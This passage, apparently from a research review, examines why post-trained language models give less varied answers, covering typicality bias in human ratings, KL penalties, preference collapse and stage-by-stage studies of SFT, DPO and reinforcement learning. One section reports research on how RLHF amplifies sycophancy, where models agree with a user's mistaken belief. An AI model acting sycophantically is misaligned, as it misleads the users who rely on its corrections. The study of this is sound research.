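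| $\alpha = 0.57$, $\beta = 0.1$ | 6.7 | 99% | 1% | 0.0006% |

The bias also keeps the rare framing at a disadvantage when the penalty is weak. Without the bias, the rare framing becomes as likely as the common one once its quality advantage reaches $\beta \ln 6$, which is 0.18 at $\beta = 0.1$. With the bias, the advantage must reach $(\alpha + \beta) \ln 6$, or 1.2. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for converting rewards into choices, gives the probability that raters pick $a$ over $b$ as $1/(1 + e^{-(r(a)-r(b))})$. Under this model, unbiased raters would have to prefer the rare framing about 77% of the time, rather than 54%, for the two framings to become equally likely. Weakening the penalty further lowers this threshold only slightly, because the $\alpha \ln 6$ term remains.

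These figures are illustrative and probably greatly overstate the sharpening for long answers. *Verbalized Sampling* fitted $\alpha$ on the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for 200-token answers is $1 + \alpha/(200\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$ that is 1.03 instead of 6.7, and the three framings would end up at about 61%, 30% and 10%. The sharpening would return at very small $\beta$, with an exponent of 3.9 at $\beta = 0.001$. The derivation therefore shows that a preference for familiar text pushes models toward common answers, but it doesn't establish that the effect is strong.

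The derivation also uses the same distribution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, in both the bonus and the KL penalty. In the bonus, it represents what people find familiar, which *Verbalized Sampling* measured with base models. In the KL penalty, it is usually the model after SFT. If SFT has already moved that model toward conventional answers, the two pressures multiply, and a single exponent no longer describes the result.

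### Preference collapse

Even raters without any taste for the familiar may not get a model that reflects their views. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the case with no penalty. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% another, the first has a slightly higher reward, and a model that maximises reward gives it every time. The KL penalty prevents this but brings in the reference model's own leanings. For two answers at $\beta = 1$, the optimum is

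$$p(a) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a)\, p_{\text{raters}}(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a)\, p_{\text{raters}}(a) + p_{\text{ref}}(b)\, p_{\text{raters}}(b)},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's split between the two and $p_{\text{raters}}$ is the raters'. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the framing of simultaneity as a convention, but the reference model gives it 2%. The trained model would give it 4.5%. As the reference share approaches zero, so does the final share, whatever the raters think. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse. They show that it would happen even with a reward model that captured human preferences perfectly, and that switching to any of a broad family of other divergences would not cure it. Stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it, because the target itself is biased.

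The direction of the collapse depends on $\beta$, though. At $\beta = 0.05$, the formula raises the raters' odds of 7 to 3 to the 20th power, which makes them about 23 million to 1. The convention framing would then take more than 99.99% of answers despite its 2% start, leaving the other 30% of raters unrepresented. So a strong penalty preserves the consensus of the training text, while a weak one imposes the raters' majority view. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, which attributes the overrepresentation of majorities to the KL penalty, describes the second effect.

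Xiao and colleagues treat matching the raters' proportions as the ideal. This is sensible for matters of taste, such as which drink to suggest, but it is a poor standard for disputes over definitions. The share of raters who favour a framing is no better a guide to its merit than the share of texts that use it.

As evidence that preference collapse occurs in practice, they generated pairs of answers with two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave nearly all the probability to one answer in a pair, while the reward model's preferences were more even. But they also point out a likely reason unrelated to opinions, which is answer length. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers are almost always far less likely. If one answer has 100 more tokens than another and the model gives each extra token a probability of one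 half, the longer answer is about $10^{30}$ times less likely, even if both mean the same thing.

They dropped the reference model and rewarded variety directly, with an optimum that matches the raters' proportions. At first this produced unreadable text. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 under the standard method. They had to bring the reference model back to mark which answers counted as natural language. With that change, their measure of mismatch with the reward model's preferences fell by 29% to 41%. Developers can't simply discard the reference model, because although it carries the consensus into the final assistant, it also keeps the assistant's sentences grammatical.

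### Where real training departs from the optimum

These results all describe the best possible solution, which training may not reach. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers implement the KL penalty. Nobody can add up the divergence over every possible answer, so programs estimate it from samples. An estimate can be right on average and still have a gradient that pushes the model in the wrong direction. One common estimator works correctly when subtracted from the reward, but when placed directly in the loss it exerts no pull toward the reference model on average, as if $\beta$ were zero. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, puts a different estimator in the loss, and its updates don't optimise the intended objective either.

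Many developers have also stopped using the penalty. Lambert reports that recipes for reasoning models often leave it out, and that the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models don't include it. Without it, the formula for the optimum doesn't apply. If several answers tie for the highest reward, every mixture of them earns the same reward, so the objective doesn't determine which one a model ends up with.

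The course of training then decides. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified learner that chooses among a few outcomes and adjusts its preferences by gradient ascent. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average reward, then

$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

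Two correct answers with equal rewards have the same $a$, but the more common one has a larger $p$. The model samples it more often, so it gets more reinforcement and the gap between them grows.

Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but with equal rewards it can be slow. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, $a$ for a correct answer equals the share of wrong answers, so the drift weakens as the model improves. Suppose two correct answers start at 30% and 20%, and a single wrong one has the other 50%. Under the equation, the split between the correct answers goes from 60 to 40 at the start to about 83 to 17 by the time the wrong answer is down to 1%. At 0.1% wrong answers it is 93 to 7, a substantial loss of variety even though both correct answers earn the same reward.

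This could explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' runs ended on a single number, especially where the penalty was weak. It fits less well with another result Lambert describes, in which reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty. The closest distribution that contains only correct answers is the starting model with its wrong answers removed, which would keep the correct answers' original odds relative to one another. A large network shares its weights across millions of prompts, so neither a three-outcome learner nor a general tendency toward nearby solutions is enough to determine how much variety it will lose.

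### Probabilities of texts and changes of concept

In every formula above, $y$ is a single text. A framing covers many texts, and its probability is the sum of theirs. Suppose a consensus framing has 60% of the probability, divided equally among 1,000 wordings, while a minority framing has 10%, all in one stock sentence. With $\gamma = 2$, each text's probability is squared before everything is rescaled. Each consensus wording starts with only 0.06%, so the stock sentence ends up about 28 times as likely as all the consensus wordings combined. The three-framing example missed this effect because it treated each framing as a single text. Sharpening favours common wordings, so it helps the consensus only if the consensus also has the most standardised wording. Often it will, because textbooks repeat one another's definitions, but heterodox schools also repeat slogans.

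The probabilities also depend on the prompt. If a user writes "let 'simultaneous' mean that two clocks agree by the following test", the probabilities that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ assigns to everything that follows change, and continuations that use the new definition may become likely.

The more serious limit on a redefinition that nobody has written comes from how reinforcement learning collects its data. At the optimum, a high enough reward can raise the probability of any answer that starts above zero, but training can only reward answers that the model produces. Shah and colleagues, for example, drew five answers per prompt in their main experiments. If a new framing had a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each answer, at that rate it would appear on average about once every 200 million prompts, so training would almost certainly end before a reward model had scored it.

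## Whether human raters prefer familiar text

The sharpening that the typicality hypothesis predicts depends on $\alpha$, the strength of raters' preference for familiar text. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in *Verbalized Sampling*. They gave reasons from psychology to expect a positive $\alpha$, then estimated it from people's ratings of model answers.

Most of the psychology concerns how a text feels to read. People like what they know (the mere-exposure effect, which Robert Zajonc described in 1968) and trust what reads easily (processing fluency). Schema congruity theory is closer to the complaint about consensus framings because it concerns ideas. It predicts that people think less critically about information that fits what they already believe. A rater who learned that simultaneity is absolute might accept the standard account but look for faults in an answer that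 calls simultaneity a convention. This research predates AI assistants, so it gives a reason to expect a bias but doesn't show how large it would be.

### The estimate from HelpSteer

Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They measured how typical each answer was by its average log-probability per token under a base model, then fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to see how well the difference in this average predicted which answer was rated more helpful. The slope of that relationship, $\alpha$, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07, so the relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance.

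The preference is modest for any one pair. In the Llama results, one standard deviation in the likelihood difference is about 0.6 per token, so the tokens of the more typical answer are on average about 1.85 times as probable. Raters would find that answer more helpful about 59% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, $\alpha$ fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49.

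They also ran a cruder check with five smaller base models and four preference datasets, one of them a version of HelpSteer. The base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence about human raters, because GPT-4 made the choices in one of the datasets. They also didn't match the answers for quality. Preferred answers are presumably better on average, and good writing may simply be easier for a base model to predict.

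### Predictable text and good text

The HelpSteer pairs have a similar problem, because two equally correct answers can differ in other qualities that make an answer helpful, namely clarity, completeness and concision. If clearer answers are easier to predict, $\alpha$ would be positive even if no rater cared about familiarity.

Dividing the logarithm of each odds ratio reported for the regressions by $\alpha$ gives the spread of the likelihood differences. For Llama, the spread is about 0.6 for the pairs with equal correctness and 1.3 for the full set. Answers that differ in correctness therefore tend to differ more in likelihood than equally correct answers do, which suggests that likelihood partly tracks quality.

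Length could also inflate the estimate. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, point out that the first few tokens of a text are hard to predict, so short texts have a lower average likelihood per token. If raters like longer answers, a regression on likelihood and correctness alone would count some of that preference as typicality bias.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to produce stories that differed in predictability but not in quality, and they could not do it reliably. They used Zephyr, a small open assistant with 7 billion parameters. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 made its stories less predictable but also less coherent. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. Pairing ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability gave a smaller contrast, and some of the less predictable ones still made little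 sense.

The two researchers judged eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and they preferred the more predictable story in six. This may reflect typicality bias, but a preference for coherent text could produce the same result. Three of the less predictable stories had breaks in logic and scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable stories. However, the median coherence scores were about the same, and eight pairs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

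The same study has some indirect evidence against a strong bias. If preference data heavily rewarded predictability, one might expect a model trained on it to favour predictable text when judging other texts. Nik Khah and Bahreini had successive training stages of Zephyr and OLMo-2 choose the better of two stories. No trained stage's estimated preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point, though the data are consistent with an increase of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. This is weak evidence, because each pair compared stories from different training stages, so predictability was confounded with everything else that training changes. A model's verdicts may also differ from what its training rewarded.

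Rewarding creativity instead is not an easy fix, at least with small models as judges. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked the SFT version of Zephyr to pick the more creative text, it chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time.

### Familiar wording and established concepts

Even if raters prefer familiar text, that preference may give established concepts little advantage. An essay that treats simultaneity as a convention consists mostly of ordinary English. Suppose it has 200 tokens and is as predictable as a standard essay except at one point, where its framing has a probability of 2% and the standard one has 98%. Its log-probability is then lower by $\ln 49$, or 3.9, but its average per token is lower by only 0.02. With $\alpha = 0.57$, raters would choose the standard essay 50.3% of the time. A few awkward phrases could reduce the unconventional essay's chance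 of being chosen by more than its framing does.

Raters might still dislike the unfamiliar idea itself, as schema congruity theory suggests, and an average over all the tokens would barely reflect it. Measuring that dislike would require pairs of answers that are equally clear, long and well argued but define the same term differently. Zhang and colleagues did not test such pairs. Their estimate is good evidence that raters favour predictable text, weaker evidence that they do so regardless of quality, and very little evidence about how they treat unconventional definitions.

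### How a bias in ratings reaches the model

A small bias in ratings can have a large effect after training. If raters choose the more familiar of two equally good answers 55% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly scores the familiar answer 0.20 higher. At $\beta = 0.05$, that difference is enough to turn an even split between the two answers into about 98% to 2% in favor of the familiar one.

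In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work through the same two steps for a different bias, sycophancy, which is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the user is wrong. They consider every pair of answers in which one agrees with a mistaken user and the other corrects the mistake, and take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters accurately, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive.

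Raters can therefore prefer agreement in most pairs without agreement getting a higher reward. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and the correction 95% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds of choosing agreement are then about −0.11, so correction gets the higher reward. Similarly, if raters mildly preferred textbook definitions in most comparisons but strongly preferred the unusual definition in a few, the textbook definitions would not get a higher reward.

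When optimisation is weak, the average reward gap determines whether agreement becomes more common. When it is strong, the highest rewards matter most, so a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can reverse the direction. The change also depends on how mixed the model's answers were before training. It would be small if nearly all of them already agreed with the user, or nearly all corrected the mistake.

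Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They took factual questions and had the user either suggest a wrong answer or challenge the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score and less common on the rest.

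The same reward model can therefore push in opposite directions on different questions. The same could be true of familiarity, since $\alpha$ can be positive across HelpSteer even if raters prefer the less typical answer on many prompts. Sycophancy could even work against consensus framings. If a user proposes a new definition, raters who reward agreement will favour an assistant that accepts it, although an assistant can accept a definition without reasoning well from it.

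### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a different prompt brings back the rarer answers. They asked the model for several answers and the probability of each. In theory, asking for a plain list also produces different answers, but only the probabilities can show how common each one is in the base model's distribution.

They tried the method on ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. In the creative writing tests they collected 30 answers to each prompt, and the list and probability prompts asked for five at a time. They measured semantic diversity as 100% minus the average similarity of the answers' embeddings:

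| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4% | 22.2% | 30.0% |
| A list of answers | 18.3% | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Answers with probabilities | 21.9% | 34.7% | 62.5% |

Asking for probabilities gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of asking for one answer, but asking for a plain list provided 59% to 89% of that gain. Part of the list's gain may come from having the earlier jokes in the same response, which lets the model avoid repeating them. Human judges also rated the answers with probabilities the most varied. On their four-point scale, jokes scored 3.01 with probabilities and 2.93 in a plain list. Stories scored 3.06 with probabilities, but only 2.76 in a plain list and 2.74 when requested one at a time.

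The advantage over a plain list was not consistent in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the answers when it could list up to 100, but 87% when it also had to give probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92% with the plain list and 94% with probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 assistant with its base model. The base model's diversity score was 22.5%. After DPO, the assistant scored 5.3% when asked for one answer at a time and about 15% when asked for probabilities. The researchers describe the higher score as recovering 66.8% of the base model's diversity. This figure comes from one model family and reflects only how spread out the answers are. The assistant's answers could be spread over different ideas, so two thirds of the base model's ideas did not necessarily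 come back.

A small test with US states comes closer to checking the content. Zhang and colleagues asked models to name every possible answer to "Name a US state", with probabilities, and compared the results with frequencies in a large public collection of web pages. For GPT-4.1, the KL divergence from those frequencies was 0.14 with this prompt, 0.44 with a request for a plain list, and 0.54 with repeated requests for a single state. The model evidently has some knowledge of how common each state is, but it could have learned this even if its base model never answered the question in those proportions.

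Other research found the same gap between the answers models can describe and the ones they give. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), one request for a distribution of travel destinations produced 35, while 300 requests for a single destination produced only two different ones. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models came closer to the distribution of people's answers when they stated a distribution directly than when researchers sampled their answers repeatedly. *CogGym* (2026) found the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the vast majority of its experiments.

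The stated probabilities are less reliable. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding that models' confidences in several candidate answers often add up to more than 1. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) cites evidence that stated probabilities diverge from the choices models actually make. A model that gives a minority framing a 10% probability may therefore use it far less often.

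Some models also respond poorly to requests for something improbable. Nik Khah and Bahreini told Zephyr to write a story that it would give a probability under 10%, but the results were no less predictable than ordinary stories, as measured by a separate model. They suggest that Zephyr wrote melodrama, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms, which may be predictable to a base model. Model size may matter, since Zhang and colleagues found gains 1.5 to 2 times as large in bigger models as in smaller ones.

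Prompting doesn't restore all of the lost variety either, and some of it needed a change to the weights. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes assistants with the base-model weights restored in some layers. Given the same request for probabilities, these assistants gave more varied answers than the unmodified ones, and their precision stayed high.

These results make it likely that many alternatives survive assistant training and that ordinary requests seldom bring them out. They don't establish that raters' preference for familiar text made the alternatives rare, because the same prompt could also work if SFT, the KL penalty or a low temperature had caused the narrowing. A strong version of the typicality account would also suggest that narrowing is universal, and it isn't. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compared four instruction-tuned models with human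 programmers on programming problems. Depending on the model, two programs by the same model were typically between 0.74 and 1.64 times as similar as two human solutions, so at least one model varied more than people did.

The method produced alternative poems, jokes, states and destinations, all of familiar kinds. New rhymes can raise a diversity score as easily as new definitions can, and none of these tests checked whether any answer changed what a term means. Zhang and colleagues say the method recovers what the base model learned in pretraining, so their work gives no reason to expect the method to produce a redefinition that nobody has written.

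## At which stage of training answers converge

Comparing copies of a model from successive training stages shows more directly what made the alternatives rare than prompting a finished assistant in different ways. Parikh's census made this comparison with one-word answers and found the largest change at SFT. Studies of longer answers disagree about which stage changes them most, partly because developers train on different data and partly because researchers measure variety differently.

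Two 2026 papers found that assistants are less varied than their base models. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, base models wrote more varied continuations of Reddit conversations than their instruction-tuned counterparts in every pair. *From Simulation to Enaction* used open requests, such as to think of a food, and its instruct model settled on fewer topics than the base model in every domain.

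### Three training lines from one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of stages. It tests 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from three lines of training that start from the same base model. Think models learn to reason in writing before they answer, and Instruct models learn to answer directly. Both lines go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

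The 15 tasks include summaries, programs, maths problems, stories and questions about contested values. Each copy gave 16 answers to every prompt at a temperature of 0.6. Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of those answers, leaving out any written reasoning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks:

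| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct end up almost equally narrow, but they lose their variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues think this difference comes from the SFT data. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 generated all 2.3 million of Think's SFT examples, while Instruct's came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. On this account, SFT trained Think to reproduce the narrow range of those two models, which left little variety for DPO to remove, while Instruct kept more of its variety until DPO.

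The explanation is plausible, but the two lines don't test it cleanly, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. That checkpoint had lost 62% of its diversity, and the second round of SFT restored 24 points. Nobody knows what the broader data would have done to the base model. The recovery does suggest that the drop in diversity from SFT isn't permanent, since more training with the same kind of loss function reversed part of it.

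The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity, because these models also learned much less, and a model that has barely changed will keep most of its variety. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, they got 49% to 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, though the average over all tasks was only 5%. The type of reward also mattered, as RL-Zero models kept 99% of their diversity when rewarded for following instructions but 88% when rewarded for code that passes tests.

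More varied wording can hide the narrowing. On story prompts, a measure of vocabulary diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language model judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

For framings, the most relevant task is the questions about contested values, where Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. This is a better measure for concepts than embedding distance, which can miss a disagreement over a definition. Contradictions outweighed agreement among Think's answers but not among Instruct's. By this measure, Instruct had lost some opposing positions as well as some variety of expression. The classifier can't show whether Think kept its opposing positions or was simply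 incoherent.

### Removed errors and lost alternatives

Some of the variety in a base model's answers comes from mistakes, which few users would miss. So for six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity both among all the answers and among only the correct ones. A drop among the correct answers is real narrowing, because it can't be explained by the model making fewer mistakes.

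The share of narrowing that was real depended on the task. It was 83% for instructions with checkable constraints, where training mostly removed acceptable alternatives, and 57% to 64% for maths problems. It was 38% and under 10% for two sets of short programming tasks, where training mostly removed wrong programs.

Nobody can separate the removal of errors from the removal of heterodox framings when the dispute is about definitions. A grader using a standard physics textbook in 1904 would have marked as an error the claim that simultaneity is a convention. Training on that grader's marks would have removed a heterodox framing, and the statistics would have shown an improvement in quality.

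Something similar happened on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Choosing the most common of 16 answers usually improves accuracy, because random mistakes differ from one another. On TruthfulQA, it was less accurate for every model than using the model's single most likely answer. Karouzos and colleagues explain that the models converged on those misconceptions.

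They also tested whether the reasoning itself narrows the answers, by inserting an empty reasoning section so that the Think models had to answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on geometry problems, but diversity hardly changed, apart from a small gain on stories. The researchers conclude that the narrowing is in the weights. This is compatible with Parikh's finding that most models give more conventional answers with reasoning switched on, because answers can become more conventional without becoming more alike.

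Raising the temperature doesn't undo much of the narrowing either. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that instruction tuning can make a model's preferred answer more than a million times as likely as the runner-up. At a temperature of 2, the highest that commercial services allow, the odds would still be about 1,100 to 1. The paper estimates that bringing out the alternatives would take a temperature near 17, where a model asked for a whole sentence would write gibberish.

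### Favourite metaphors before and after SFT

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that pretraining creates the convergence and that later stages only reveal and strengthen it. They began with the 100 open-ended queries from *Artificial Hivemind* and collected 50 answers to each from two open model families. The average similarity of a model's answers to the same query was:

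| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues interpret these numbers as showing that answers have already converged after SFT and converge modestly more later. That is a fair description of OLMo 3, but less so of Tülu. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers with different ideas typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so the Tülu models may not have repeated ideas much after SFT. DPO then reduced the average distance between their answers by about a third. The test also left out the base models, which don't answer questions reliably, so it doesn't show how much of the similarity SFT added.

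The same queries produced the most uniform answers at every stage, with rank correlations of at least 0.87 between consecutive stages. DPO and RLVR therefore mostly intensified a pattern already present after SFT. To find out where the pattern came from, Fortier and colleagues ran their own SFT on the base Llama 3.1 8B model. They used 950 general examples from LIMA, a dataset of mostly human-written answers, and added 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the metaphors was about the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images that models usually choose for those topics.

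Learning the format was enough to make the model favour certain metaphors. When asked for 100 metaphors on each topic, the trained model most often called time a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow, language a map and hope a compass. On average, the most common metaphor made up 39% of the answers on a topic. The SFT data contained none of these pairings, so the model must have learned them in pretraining.

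Next they added a single example for each topic. When the example used the favourite image, that image's share rose to an average of 69%, and reached 92% for one topic. An example with the sixth most common image (a thief, for the topic of time) had much less effect, leaving that image's share between 1% and 12%.

The researchers also trained the model on images it had never produced, comparing time to a sandwich, doubt to a piece of sushi left out too long and hope to ice cream after a breakup. The model did not adopt any of them, even after 14 passes through the dataset. Most runs updated only a small set of added weights, but the food images also appeared in 0% of the answers when the researchers repeated the test and updated all of the model's weights.

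Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but can't introduce it, though another of their experiments undermines the second half of that claim. When they repeated the implausible metaphor for time in the training data, the model learned it after five to seven copies, less than 1% of about a thousand examples. They reply that even one copy is a generous test, because models converge on many answers that never appear in their SFT data. That is a good reason to think that pretraining supplies many of the favourites, but it doesn't show that SFT can't add others.

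Other research suggests that SFT or a later stage does add some convergence. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared how 15 base models and their instruction-tuned versions chose a number from a set of 30. Every tuned model chose less evenly than its base model. In one pair, the base model chose 17 most often, 18% of the time, while the tuned version chose 15 more than 99% of the time. The base models' preferences didn't predict which number the tuned models would settle on. Similarly, Parikh's "serendipity" became the larger OLMo model's favourite word only after SFT.

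Metaphors may differ from numbers because human writing has strong conventions about what time resembles and few about which number to pick. If so, an established definition in physics would be more like the metaphor of time as a river, in that pretraining would already favour it and SFT would strengthen it.

### How base models respond to different openings

Fortier and colleagues then looked for convergence in three base models without any further training. Their plainest prompt introduced a metaphor about time and left the model to finish a sentence beginning "time is". The answers varied, with images ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help" in front of the same prompt, Llama 3.1 called time a river in 87% of its answers. Olmo 3 called it a thief in 85%, and Qwen3 in 76%. Answers on other topics converged less. The most common image for nostalgia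 made up 16% to 31% of answers, depending on the model.

Part of the contrast comes from the measurement, because answers to the plain prompt often didn't have the form "X is a Y" and the program couldn't reliably pick out their images. But a further test showed the same sensitivity to context. Llama 3.1 completed the unfinished sentence after reading three other metaphors, which varied in how conventional they were. After three clichés, 82% of the answers used the image of a river and 17% used a thief. After three less common but sensible metaphors, the river's share fell to 27%, and most of the other answers were spread over 26 different images.

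A base model that has fitted its training text well should behave this way, because clichés tend to occur near other clichés. The base model therefore has a narrow set of answers in some contexts and a wide set in others. SFT then trains the model to answer every question with assistant-like text, which may keep it in one of the narrow contexts. Both sides of the dispute would then be partly right, because the favoured answers would come from pretraining and SFT would make the model give them constantly.

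The favourites also changed during training. With the helpful opening, the Llama base model's favourites were a time machine for nostalgia, a bridge for language and a light for hope. After the SFT experiment, they were a photograph, a map and a compass. Only the river and the shadow stayed the same. Fortier and colleagues suggest that base models have several strong associations for a topic and that different prompts or SFT data bring out different ones. If so, the choice of SFT data affects which of the framings in the literature becomes an assistant's default.

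### Evidence that preference tuning matters

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, reaches the opposite conclusion and attributes the convergence to DPO. Liu asked models each TruthfulQA question ten times, grouped the answers by the word pairs they shared, and counted the questions for which all ten answers fell into one group. In the model family that includes Zephyr, the share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO.

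This measure misses most of the narrowing that SFT could cause. If SFT reduced the number of different answers to a question from ten to two, the score would stay at zero. Liu also reports the average uncertainty about the next token, which changes more gradually. It fell from 1.175 to 1.055 after SFT and then to 0.776 after DPO, so in this family SFT accounts for about 30% of the total decline and DPO for the rest.

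Liu's most striking result is for Qwen3-14B, where the share of questions with a single group of answers was 1.0% for the base model and 28.5% for the assistant. This comparison covers only the two ends of training, so any stage in between could be responsible. Severity also varied a great deal between developers. Tülu 3, which went through both DPO and RLVR, had a share of only 0.5%.

Whether DPO made Tülu's answers converge depends on the measure. The answers became clearly more similar according to Fortier and colleagues' embeddings, but Liu found almost no questions whose answers all fell into a single group. In Parikh's census, the same stage made Tülu's one-word answers slightly less conventional. These results are compatible because ten answers can move closer together in meaning while still differing in wording, and we can't infer much from either about which tree a model names first.

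The differences between model families mostly fit the pattern that Karouzos and colleagues describe, in which DPO removes more diversity where SFT has left more. After SFT, Tülu's answers were more varied than OLMo 3's, and DPO narrowed them more. On reasoning tasks, SFT alone can cause most of the loss. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* found that as SFT improved models' first attempts, it quickly lowered their chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning didn't restore that chance.

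A study of stories offers a different kind of evidence for preference tuning. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models from different developers write 20,000 stories without instructions about content. More than half featured a lighthouse, 26.5% had a character named Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 stock words.

The researchers then searched for those words in OLMo 3's published training data. "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, but about 4 times per million in the fiction that OLMo 3 saw in pretraining and 53 times per million in the stories from its later training. At least one of the stock words appeared in 3.0% of the stories in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

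Hamilton and Mimno suspect that stories converge during DPO and reinforcement learning, because the stock words are densest in the data for those stages. But they didn't compare copies of the model from before and after each stage, and the SFT data contain far more stories with stock words, about 2,100 compared with about 900 in the other two stages combined. The study gives stronger evidence that the model isn't simply reproducing the frequencies in its training data from any stage, since it would then seldom write about Elias. The researchers speculate that training models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content pushes them toward the few stories that are certain to be safe, but they haven't tested this.

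These results are of little use for testing the typicality hypothesis, which concerns what human raters prefer. Most of the preference pairs for Olmo 3's Think line came from Delta Learning, which pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's and treats the stronger model's as preferred. The Instruct line added pairs judged by a GPT model. The 23 points that Instruct lost at DPO therefore can't be direct evidence of a bias in human ratings. To test for that bias, researchers would have to run the same tuning on human ratings with and without a correction for familiarity and compare how much variety each version loses.

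### Convergence inherited from other models

Comparing copies of one model from different training stages shows when its variety falls, but the cause may lie in another model's training. Suppose that two base models each give a minority framing 10% of the time. Preference tuning cuts the first model's share to 1%, and a developer then uses that model to write the SFT examples for the second. Since SFT trains a model to match its examples, the second model's share also falls toward 1%. Comparing the second model's stages would show nearly all of this loss at SFT and little left for DPO to remove, although the first model's preference tuning was the original cause.

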